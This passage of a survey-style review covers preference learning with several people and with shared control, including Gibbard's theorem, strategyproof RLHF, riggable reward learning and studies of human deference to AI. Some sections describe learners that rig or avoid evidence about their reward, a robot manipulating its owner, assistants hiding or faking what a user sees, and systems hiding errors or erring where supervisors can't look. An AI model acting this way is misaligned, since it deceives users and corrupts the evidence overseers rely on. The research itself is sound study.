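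A study of shopping comes closer to the original problem. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater they were supposed to buy. Participants could state a preference, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. All of them needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature. They stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after reading an explanation. The study counted any stated preference as a success, so it doesn't show whether people would have been happy with the sweater.

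The researchers then built simulated customers who form preferences in this way and tested five language models as shopping assistants. GPT-5.2 led customers to the right product 57% of the time when they could answer any question, but 28% of the time when they needed examples or explanations to form some of their preferences. The models asked many questions and showed products, but hardly ever explained anything.

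In *DiscoverLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models by rewarding them whenever a simulated user discovered a more specific wish. The models learned to offer varied options while the user's wishes were vague and to refine one option once the wishes became clear. This is close to exploring for someone, watching her reaction and then acting. In a study of writing tasks, 75 people were more satisfied and finished sooner with DiscoverLLM than with the comparison models. The simulated users in both projects keep every preference they form, whereas a real customer may stop liking a sweater after a week.

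## Several people with different aims

A household robot may have to serve everyone who lives in the house. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that serves several people, each with her own reward function, and tries to maximise the sum of their rewards. In an assistance game with one human, she and the robot share a reward function, so she has no reason to mislead it. With several people, each would prefer a robot that served only her, and she may get closer to that by exaggerating her preferences.

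Suppose two housemates each set the thermostat for an hour while the robot watches, and the robot then keeps the house at the average of the two settings all winter. Ann likes 19 degrees and Beth likes 23, so if both are honest, they get 21. But if Beth sets 27, the average is 23, which is what she wants. Ann would then have to set 11 to bring the average back to 19. If the dial only goes from 15 to 27, Ann ends up setting 15 and Beth 27, and the robot still keeps the house at 21. It can infer from these settings that Beth likes the house warmer than Ann does, but not what temperature either of them prefers.

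### Gibbard's theorem

A theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard limits how well any other rule for combining the settings could solve this. A procedure for making a joint decision is "straightforward" if everyone always has an action that is best for her whatever the others do. Gibbard proved in 1973 that a procedure that doesn't involve chance can be straightforward only if it allows at most two outcomes or lets one person decide. In 1978 he proved that a straightforward procedure that does involve chance must amount to drawing lots between procedures that each have one of these two defects.

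Fickinger and colleagues apply the theorem to learning from demonstrations. Each person demonstrates one of a finite number of paths, and the robot's learning rule turns these demonstrations into a path for the robot, so the demonstrations work like ballots. If people care only about what the robot does afterwards, every learning rule either has one of Gibbard's defects or sometimes gives someone a reason to adapt her demonstration to the others'. The robot could pick one person at random and copy her, which would give no one a reason to misrepresent what she wants, but it would then ignore what the rest of the household wants.

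### A path that shifts the inferred reward

Fickinger and colleagues wrote a program that finds a misleading demonstration for a robot that uses maximum-entropy IRL. Such a robot pools all the demonstrations and looks for a reward function under which its own behaviour would have the same average features as the demonstrations. With N people, someone who wants the average to match her ideal should demonstrate N times her ideal, minus the sum of what the others demonstrate. This is how Beth arrived at 2 × 23 − 19 = 27.

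Some combinations of features are impossible in a house or on a grid, so the program finds the path that comes closest. The researchers tested it on a 5 × 6 grid with three features and paths of 40 steps. The strategic person gave the features weights of 0.9, 1 and 0. Her best demonstration was the path she liked best when the other person valued only the first feature. When the other person valued only the third, which was worth nothing to her, she did better with a different path, which changed the reward function that the robot inferred and the route it then took.

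This is a single example, and the program had the other person's demonstration in advance. But a second paper with the same main title, by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), shows that the calculation takes only polynomial time, so people can't rely on its difficulty to keep others honest.

### Making a misleading action expensive

Beth's trick got her a winter at 23 degrees, and she only had to put up with one uncomfortable hour. If she had to live at 27 degrees for a month before the robot took over for a day, she would probably set the temperature she likes. Gibbard's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that people care only about the final outcome and not about the ballots themselves.

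Fickinger and colleagues turn this idea into a bandit problem with several options, such as dishes for a shared dinner. Each person knows her reward for every dish, and her rewards add up to 1. In each round the robot either chooses the dish itself or gives one person control. It sees what she chooses but not how much anyone enjoys it.

In their scheme, plurality voting with shared control, each person controls T rounds. The robot takes the dish she chose most often as her vote, and then cooks the dish with the most votes for one round. Suppose nobody values any dish at more than C, and everyone values her favourite at least ε more than her next choice. To cast a false vote, a person has to choose something other than her favourite in at least half of her rounds, which costs her at least εT/2. She can gain at most C from the robot's one round. Lying therefore can't pay if

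T > 2C/ε.

With C = 1 and ε = 0.1, each person needs more than 20 rounds. More than two dishes can win under the scheme, and no single person decides the winner, so it avoids both of the defects Gibbard identified.

However, the robot contributes very little. With three housemates, people choose at least 63 dinners before the robot chooses one. If the robot were going to cook the winning dish 100 times, a successful lie could be worth 100 times as much, and each person would need more than 2,000 rounds to remove her reason to lie. That figure assumes the worst case, in which she is certain that her lie will change the result. If she thought it had a one-in-twenty chance of doing so, a little over 100 rounds would be enough.

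### How much people must do themselves

In their second paper, Fickinger and colleagues generalise the argument. Each person maximises w (β in the paper) times the reward from her own demonstration, plus the reward from what the robot does afterwards. Fickinger and colleagues call a mechanism "collegial" if people get enough of the reward through their own actions.

A person who makes a misleading choice loses at least wε and gains at most C, so honesty is best whenever w > C/ε. If rewards are whole numbers, ε is at least 1, so w > C is enough. With C = 1 and ε = 0.1, w has to exceed 10. Under the plurality scheme, the threshold for w is twice as high because a person can mislead the scheme while still choosing her favourite in half of her rounds.

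These bounds apply to a single choice. If the robot acts for 40 steps, its path can be worth up to 40C to someone who may have given up very little to influence it. With whole-number rewards, the weight would have to exceed 40C to guarantee honesty. In the researchers' grid, the strategic person became honest once the weight was above about 100, and the total reward from the robot's path rose significantly.

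Above the bound, every learning rule is straightforward, even a foolish one, because nobody has enough at stake in the robot's behaviour to give up reward to influence it. The guarantee is therefore most reliable when the robot's behaviour matters little to people. If a robot takes over most of the housework, people have much more reason to mislead it.

Fickinger and colleagues illustrate the opposite extreme with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016. Within a day, pranksters had taught it to post racist comments, without facing any consequences themselves. The researchers argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where such messages do have consequences.

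### Three voters and three dishes

Smaller consequences can still reduce the temptation to lie. Suppose three people vote on three dishes, the dish with the most votes wins, and a random draw settles ties. One voter values the dishes at a, b and c, in descending order, and these values add up to 1. Lying can help her only if one of the others votes for her second choice and the other for her third. An honest vote then produces a three-way tie, worth 1/3 to her on average. If she votes for her second choice instead, it wins and she gets b, so she gains by lying if b is above 1/3. This is true of one third of all possible reward functions.

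Now suppose she also has to eat the dish she votes for, and that meal counts as much as the shared one. An honest vote is then worth a + 1/3 and the lie is worth 2b. With values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, lying would have been better for her before, but now honesty gives her 0.83 and the lie gives her 0.8. She lies only if 2b is greater than a + 1/3, which is true of one ninth of all possible reward functions.

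The second paper reports these proportions. The first paper states that the consequences remove 1/9 of cases, but the calculation shows that they remove 2/9 and leave 1/9.

### When the best option is nobody's favourite

Honest votes for a favourite dish may still not tell the robot what to cook. Fickinger and colleagues give an example with two people and three options:

| | Curry | Pasta | Fish |
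|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Beth | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Pasta is best for the two of them together, but neither would ever choose it. The robot needs to see only one choice from a single person who always chooses her favourite, but with several people it can lose reward in every round no matter how many choices it sees.

The example also shows a drawback of sharing control. While Ann and Beth are in charge, each chooses to suit herself, and every dinner produces 0.6 instead of 0.8. If each controls 21 rounds, they lose 8.4 in total. The robot then sees a tie between curry and fish, so it also cooks one of those.

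In larger groups the loss can be much worse. Voting theorists measure it by "distortion", the highest possible ratio between the total reward of the best option and that of the chosen option. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) gives a proof that plurality voting with M options has a distortion of at most M², or 100 for ten options. The winner is the favourite of at least 1/M of the people, and each of them values it at 1/M or more. Its average reward across the group is therefore at least 1/M², while the best option's average is at most 1.

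Full rankings help little if the rule always picks the same winner for the same rankings, because any such rule still has distortion of order M². A rule that combines rankings with some randomness can do far better, but the robot has to find out everyone's complete ranking to use it.

To get the ranking, Fickinger and colleagues have the robot carry out a person's choice only if it hasn't already done so on one of her earlier turns in control. Ann gets curry on her first turn. Asking for it again would get her nothing, so she asks for pasta, and then for fish. People prefer rewards sooner, so they have a reason to choose in order of preference.

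Each option scores 1 point for each person who ranks it first, 1/2 for each who ranks it second, 1/3 for each who ranks it third, and so on. At the end, the robot picks an option with probability proportional to its score. After each round of turns, there is also a small chance that the robot stops and picks an option completely at random. With ten options, this chance is 6.7% per round, so the probability that it happens at some point in the ten rounds is about one half.

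The distortion is at most of the order of √(M log M), or about 5 for ten options if constants are ignored. In *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting*, Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues (2022) report that no rule that keeps people honest can improve on this order. If everyone were honest anyway, the best possible order would be √M, or about 3.

The bound concerns the worst case, and the rule can do poorly in easier cases. For Ann and Beth, curry and fish each score 4/3 and pasta scores 1. The robot cooks pasta 30% of the time, for an average total of 0.661, slightly less than the 0.667 it would get by picking a dish at random.

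A person's choices are much more informative if the robot refuses to repeat an action. Suppose all rankings of ten options are equally likely. An optimal demonstrator who always gets what she chooses reveals only her favourite, which is 3.3 bits of information. If the robot refuses repeats, she can reveal her complete ranking, which is 21.8 bits. The robot gets this extra information by changing what her actions lead to, as it did when it varied the speed of the trolley.

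However, the scoring rule keeps people honest here, not shared control. The rule is strategyproof, meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting her preferences, even when people only announce their rankings. Each person has the same points to give out whatever order she chooses, and she does best to give the most points to the dish she values most. Where people can easily write down a ranking, the robot could just ask for one, and Ann could avoid the fish.

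### Feedback without consequences

Developers of language models face a similar problem on a larger scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), labellers compare pairs of answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind they prefer. A labeller doesn't have to use the answer she picks, so she loses nothing by misreporting her preference.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that a single strategic labeller can make the result almost arbitrarily bad under an existing method for combining diverse preferences. In their example, the labeller disagrees strongly with everyone else and exaggerates her preference about a feature that nobody, including her, cares much about. They also use Gibbard's theorem to show that, with k labellers, any strategyproof method can produce only 1/k of the best possible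 total reward.

Their remedy is to estimate each labeller's weights separately and take the median for each feature. If a third housemate likes 21 degrees, the median of 19, 21 and 23 is 21, and it stays at 21 when Beth sets 27. Because the weights are estimated, the method is only approximately strategyproof, but labellers can gain less by lying as each provides more comparisons. The guarantee holds only if the model can adjust each feature independently, which it couldn't do if, for example, more detailed answers were always longer.

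*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the developers already have each person's reported preferences. It proves that a model can remove any incentive to misreport preferences by holding a separate vote on every choice it will face. Only the direction of a vote counts, so exaggerating achieves nothing, but the model also can't account for some people caring much more than others. Following the preferences of one person drawn at random is also strategyproof, and the paper shows that a single model can give everyone the same expected reward as this lottery.

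Both papers study people who report preferences instead of acting on them, so neither can rely on what people would lose by acting misleadingly to keep them honest.

### Whether people will pay to mislead

The collegial bounds assume that a person won't give up more reward than she can gain from the robot. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, tested how people behave when a machine learns from them. Their 213 participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and neither gets anything if the other rejects the offer. Participants who knew their choices would train an AI rejected offers of $3 or less significantly more often than a control group did. In a second experiment, people did this even when only others would encounter the AI.

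Rejecting $3 cost participants less than a cent on average, because they received only 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round out of 24. The experiments therefore don't show that people would accept 20 bad dinners to influence a robot, but they suggest that the bounds leave out a motive. C measures only what a person can gain for herself, and someone who also cares how the robot will treat strangers has more reason to mislead it.

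People may not weigh costs and gains at all. For *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), the same researchers told participants that they were training an AI to respond to proposals that they or others would make later. Participants tended to reject unfair offers, even though they could have earned more, both immediately and later, by accepting them and so teaching the AI to do the same.

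## How sharing control can distort the evidence

Housemates can mislead a robot on purpose by exaggerating their preferences. A robot that shares control can also get misleading evidence from one honest person, because its actions affect what she sees, what she says and, over time, what she wants.

### Steering the answer

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies learners that infer a reward function while trying to satisfy it. Such a learner may have an incentive to seek evidence for a reward function that is easy to satisfy.

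In one example, a child chooses a career by asking one parent and accepting the answer. If the answer is "banker", the child can expect a reward of 10, and if it is "doctor", only 1, because doctors have a harder time succeeding. The child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and that asking the mother reduces the reward by 1. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 expected from asking the father, and so accepts a certain loss in order to choose which reward function counts. Asking the father would have given 1 more under either reward function: 10 instead of 9 for a banker, and 1 instead of 0 for a doctor.

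Armstrong and colleagues define a learning process as a rule that gives each reward function R a probability, based on the history h of everything that has happened. The process is riggable if the learner's choice of policy can change the average reward function that it expects to end up with. It is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment μ, and the learner merely finds out those facts:

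P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h), summed over all possible environments μ.

The learner's actions affect the history h, and so how much it learns, but not P(R | μ), the probability of the reward function R given the environment μ. If the parents always agree, the child's learning process is uninfluenceable, because the child learns the same fact from either parent.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still lead to very bad behaviour. Suppose a coin toss decides which colour a chess program plays, and the program is rewarded if that colour wins. Before the toss, the program can swap the rewards for a white win and a black win. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. The program makes the swap because it is then rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning.

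A learner can also avoid evidence about what it should value. Armstrong and colleagues trained a learner in a small grid where both parents would say "doctor" if asked about a career. As long as it asked neither, its learning rule gave each career a probability of one half. It avoided both parents and went straight for the banker's money, which it valued at 4.9 but which was worth −0.1 under the correct reward function.

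Bayesian learners like those in the earlier sections are uninfluenceable if the person's reward function is fixed and their model of her is correct. Suppose a robot assigns equal probability to its owner preferring tea or coffee. If it asks neutrally, she names the drink she prefers 80% of the time. If it asks "Tea, as usual?", she says yes 95% of the time when she prefers tea and 60% of the time when she prefers coffee. A robot that accounts for this gives less weight to a "yes" after the leading question, so its average probability for tea stays at 50% whichever question it asks. If the robot instead treats every answer as 80% reliable, its average probability for tea rises to 67% after the leading question. If tea is also less work to make, the robot has an incentive to ask that question.

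Talking to a program designed to manipulate people can change their preferences considerably. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, a 2025 experiment, people rated their options before and after talking to a program. For one kind of decision, ratings shifted in the harmful direction for 60% of those who talked to a manipulative program and 28% of those who talked to a neutral one, compared with 42% and 13% for another kind.

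Armstrong and colleagues propose a counterfactual remedy. A robot told to satisfy the wishes that its owner will write down in an hour could gain by influencing what she writes. If it instead has to satisfy the wishes she would have written down had nobody switched it on, influencing her achieves nothing. Learners with a rule of this kind behaved correctly in the grid. But a household robot would have to predict what its owner would have written, and Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process which people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. Designers would therefore have to get a lot right in advance.

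A learner that only watches the demonstrator can't steer the evidence it receives. The risk of steering is greatest when the learner chooses what to ask or show while it is already working for reward, as assistance games and delegation allow. A robot that learns by avoiding takeovers has a similar incentive to make its mistakes where its supervisor isn't looking.

### Values or mistakes

The robot that asked the leading question went wrong because it had a poor model of how its owner answers. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the robot could not learn a correct model from her behaviour alone.

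We can model a person as a reward function and a planner. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all her biases. The learner observes only the behaviour. If a person always makes tea, she may like tea and choose well, hate tea and always choose what she likes least, or have no preference and follow a habit. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is some planner that would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

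A learner can't work out what a person values just by preferring the simplest explanation of her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. In one of the simplest explanations, the person values nothing and just behaves as she does. In another, she gets a reward of 1 for whatever she does. Both need only a few instructions beyond a description of her behaviour, whereas a realistic explanation also has to specify her biases. Even if the learner found the realistic explanation, it could reverse every reward, assume that she pursues the opposite of her reward function, and get an explanation of nearly the same length. It therefore couldn't use simplicity to determine whether she loves tea or hates it. The arguments that realistic explanations are longer are informal, but the reversal would work even if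 they were wrong.

Sharing control does not remove this ambiguity. The proof already assumes that the learner knows what the demonstrator would do in every situation, so observing the demonstrator in new situations would add no information. Cao and colleagues could identify a reward function from two environments only because they assumed that the demonstrator was noisily rational.

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the problem with the example of a poker player, Alice, whose hand loses only if her opponent Bob holds two particular cards. Alice stays in the game, perhaps because she wants the money and is relying on the odds. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and his confident play has convinced her that he holds those cards. A learner with some control over the game could show her Bob's hand. If she then stays in only when her hand is better, she seems to want the money.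 But this conclusion assumes that she tries to get what she wants.

Extra control is useful once the learner makes such an assumption, because new situations can then distinguish between the remaining explanations. For example, to work out the mistake of the woman with the reversed camera, the robot had to assume that she was trying to fetch the jar. Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions normative, because they define what counts as a mistake and no observation can establish them. People often agree about when someone is being irrational, so they must share some of these assumptions, and researchers could try to write them down. Researchers could also study how a person reaches her decisions, if they could tell what each step means.

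Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that very mild errors in the model of behaviour can cause very large errors in the inferred reward function. The Boltzmann model helps show why. With β = 1, the model implies that someone who picks the better of two options 99% of the time values it 4.6 more than the other, and that someone who picks it 99.9% of the time values it 6.9 more. An error about fewer than one choice in a hundred can therefore make the inferred difference 50% too large.

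Researchers can also change how people answer. Suppose a person compares two clips of a robot. In one, it starts next to a cup and wastes time before picking it up. In the other, it starts far away and moves towards the cup by the best route, but doesn't reach it. Someone who adds up the rewards within each clip prefers the first, while someone who looks for mistakes prefers the second. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tests training and question designs for getting people to compare clips the way the learner assumes. Changing the wording of the question had a significant effect only for some models of preference in some settings. This approach makes answers easier to interpret, but designers still have to choose the model of preference.

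Even passive observation depends on a model of the person. Schemes that also interpret when she takes over, why she stays silent or whether she is teaching need more assumptions, and each can be wrong. Shared control adds the danger that the learner will change her behaviour and then count it as evidence of what she values. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a system that concludes manipulative advertising is popular because people buy the product.

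A robot may manipulate its owner even when it is almost certain that manipulated behaviour is not evidence of what she values. Suppose it can leave her alone, which is worth 10 to her, or manipulate her into a new habit. It is 99% sure that the habit would not reflect her values, in which case the result is worth 9.9. If the habit did reflect her values, it would be easy to satisfy and worth 30. The expected value of manipulating her is 0.99 × 9.9 + 0.01 × 30 ≈ 10.1, so a robot that maximises expected reward would manipulate her.

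### Controlling what the person sees

People choose based on what they can see, and a robot often has some control over that. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies assistance games in which neither player sees everything. An action interferes with the human's observations if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but given her a more informative view. Emmons and colleagues find three reasons why even an assistant that shares her exact reward function might interfere.

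The assistant may know something it can't tell the user. Suppose she asks for a list of the available versions of a software package, and only the assistant knows which work with her other software. Its best policy is to hide the incompatible ones. Hiding an item removes information when considered on its own, but if she knows why the assistant hides items, she learns more from the shorter list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's policy as a whole does not interfere with the user's observations, even if some of its individual actions do.

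The second reason is to find out what she prefers. In the paper's example, a user cares a lot about whether a computer has a fast graphics processor or a fast ordinary one, and a little about which of two brands it is. Both available computers have fast ordinary processors, so her choice would reveal only which brand she likes. If the assistant makes one of them look as if it has a fast graphics processor instead, her choice reveals the strong preference, which the assistant can use in later bookings. The robot with the trolley also changed a choice to make it more informative, but its owner knew the real risk. The computer user chooses between options that don't exist, and the method works only while she believes the display. If she started to doubt it, the assistant would have to infer what she thought was really available.

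The third reason is that the user makes mistakes. Suppose one of two settings is worth 0, and the other is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A manual identifies the better setting and gives the size of the difference, while a short summary only identifies the better setting. After reading the manual, a Boltzmann user with β = 1 picks the better setting 73% of the time if it is worth 1 and 99.9% of the time if it is worth 7, for an average reward of 3.86. After reading the summary, she treats the better setting as worth 4 and picks it 98% of the time, for an average of 3.93, so the assistant does slightly better by withholding the manual. But she then errs equally often whether the better setting is worth 1 or 7, so her choices no longer show how large the difference is. The advantage of withholding the manual depends on the Boltzmann model, and Emmons and colleagues did not test it with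 people.

The first reason disappears if the assistant has no private information or can tell her what it knows. The second disappears if the two can send each other messages, or if she plays optimally, perhaps by using her choice of brand as a prearranged code for her stronger preference. The third disappears if she stops making mistakes. Emmons and colleagues expect the problem to persist in practice because messages take time and people can misunderstand them.

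In another simulation, a human chose between five products. She saw one attribute of each product, and the assistant saw the other attribute of some of them. When the assistant had no private information, every product it hid lowered the average reward. The more it knew, the more it gained by hiding products, but only up to a point, because hiding also removed information that only she had. When she chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five products, which left her no choice and so revealed nothing about what she valued.

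An assistant with the right objective can also have a strong reason to reveal bad news. In another example, an installation fails half the time, and the user can then run an experiment worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a report, the experiment has an expected value of −0.5, so she doesn't run it and gets nothing. With a report, she runs it only after a success and gets 0.5 on average. The optimal assistant therefore turns reporting on. Emmons and colleagues contrast this with earlier work showing that training on human ratings can reward a system for hiding its errors.

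The risk of distortion is greatest with remote supervisors and advisors who see only what the robot shows them when it hands over control. Kosoy's guarantee for delegation does not cover the related case of a corrupt advisor, whose choices no longer provide any evidence of what the advisor values.

### A person who defers to the machine

In many schemes the machine acts first and the person corrects it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how much this order affects the person's judgement. In a preregistered experiment, 410 people labelled excerpts from community conversations by theme, such as people's reasons for getting vaccinated. Some saw labels suggested by a language model, while a control group saw none. A label counted if at least three of five people chose it.

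People chose 40% of GPT-4's suggested labels when they couldn't see the suggestions and 81 to 87% when they could, even when they knew that the suggestions came from an AI. Their answers also became more alike. All five people agreed on 8% of the model's labels without suggestions and 38% when the interface highlighted them. One reason for getting vaccinated, "basing decisions on data", appeared 4 times in the unassisted labels and 19 times in the assisted ones.

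The model also appeared much more accurate when scored against the assisted labels. Its F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, was 0.79 against those labels and 0.47 against the unassisted ones. People took longer with suggestions, 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt compared with 54 without them, although they also had to rate the suggestions. These labels have no independent right answer, so some people may have changed their minds for good reasons. But their agreement was no longer independent evidence, and a learner that counted it as such would partly be using its own output, passed through a person, as evidence.

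Suppose a robot's owner accepts 95% of the proposals she would have chosen herself and 70% of those she wouldn't. If the robot starts with a 50% probability that a proposal matches her preference, her acceptance should raise this to only 58%. If the robot wrongly assumes she accepts just 10% of the proposals she wouldn't have chosen, it raises the probability to 90%. This kind of error is therefore more likely to affect corrections and interventions than demonstrations she starts herself.

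Letting the demonstrator choose before she sees the machine's proposal partly protects her choices from its influence. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a group of twelve faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. They changed it 32.7% of the time when the AI disagreed and 0.3% of the time when it agreed. The AI's answer couldn't affect the first answer in the same round. But the AI was biased, and working with it increased people's own bias, which affected their first answers in later rounds. To measure this drift, a learner needs comparison choices from people who haven't worked with it.

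### A person whose preferences and skills change

Preferences can also change while a person uses a machine. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) followed people through four weeks of daily conversations with an AI and asked at the start and end whom they would rather talk to about personal issues. The share who preferred AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2% among those whose conversations were about personal topics, and fell from 20.2% to 19.0% among those who talked about other things. After adjustment for initial preference, the odds of preferring AI at the end were three times as high in the personal group. An assistant that inferred people's preferences in the fourth week would have been measuring preferences that its own conversations had helped to create.

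Writing with a machine can have a similar effect. Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues studied an autocomplete system that favoured one side of issues such as the death penalty. This is blended control, because the person and the system produce the text together. According to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, in experiments with about 2,500 people, users' opinions moved about half a point towards the system's side on a five-point scale, even if they didn't accept its text. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that warnings about the bias did not prevent the shift, and that the suggestions had a stronger effect than prewritten arguments. Telling people about a machine's influence may therefore not be enough to protect the evidence they provide.

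If a robot changes what its owner wants, better inference doesn't settle whether it should serve her old preferences or her new ones. Suppose it serves her only tea until she comes to like tea. This was a mistake by her old preferences but a success by her new ones. If the robot goes by the new ones, it has a reason to change her, but if it goes by the old ones, it has to ignore changes she may be glad of. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models this with a reward function that can change over time and that the machine can influence. It compares eight definitions of what the machine should aim for and finds that each either permits undesirable influence or may be too cautious to be practical. Assistants that work with one person for months are the most likely to face this problem.

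A person's skill also changes, and this affects what a learner should infer from her mistakes. If she gets out of practice and her β falls from 2 to 1, a learner that still assumes β is 2 will conclude that everything matters half as much to her as before.

Assistance can hide a person's real level of skill. In *Cyber Racing Coach* (2025), 48 people drove a simulated race car, with 25 training runs between two unassisted tests. One group trained with full steering assistance and scored about 95 out of 100 by the end of training, but only 63 on the final test. On that test, a group that had practised alone scored 68, which was not significantly different, and a group whose assistance had faded during training scored 87, significantly more than either. The fully assisted group had still improved from 39 before training, but a learner that judged them by their assisted driving would have overestimated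 their skill by about 30 points. The final test came after a break of only ten minutes, so the study doesn't show how long the differences last.

People who share control may have trouble improving because they can't tell which results come from their own actions. *Proximal State Nudging* (Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that steers people towards the states where they have the most to learn. For each state, it estimates how much better a person would do with assistance than without it. A large difference suggests that the task is neither too easy nor hopeless for that person. The method favours such states and reduces its assistance there, so that people experience the results of their own actions.

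In two driving tasks with 60 people, unassisted skill improved up to seven times as much as with standard blending, and people had half as many collisions as when they practised alone. However, the method requires a definition of good driving. A robot that is still inferring what its owner values could instead let her act alone from time to time. She would lose its help then, but she would stay in practice, and the robot would see choices she made without its help.
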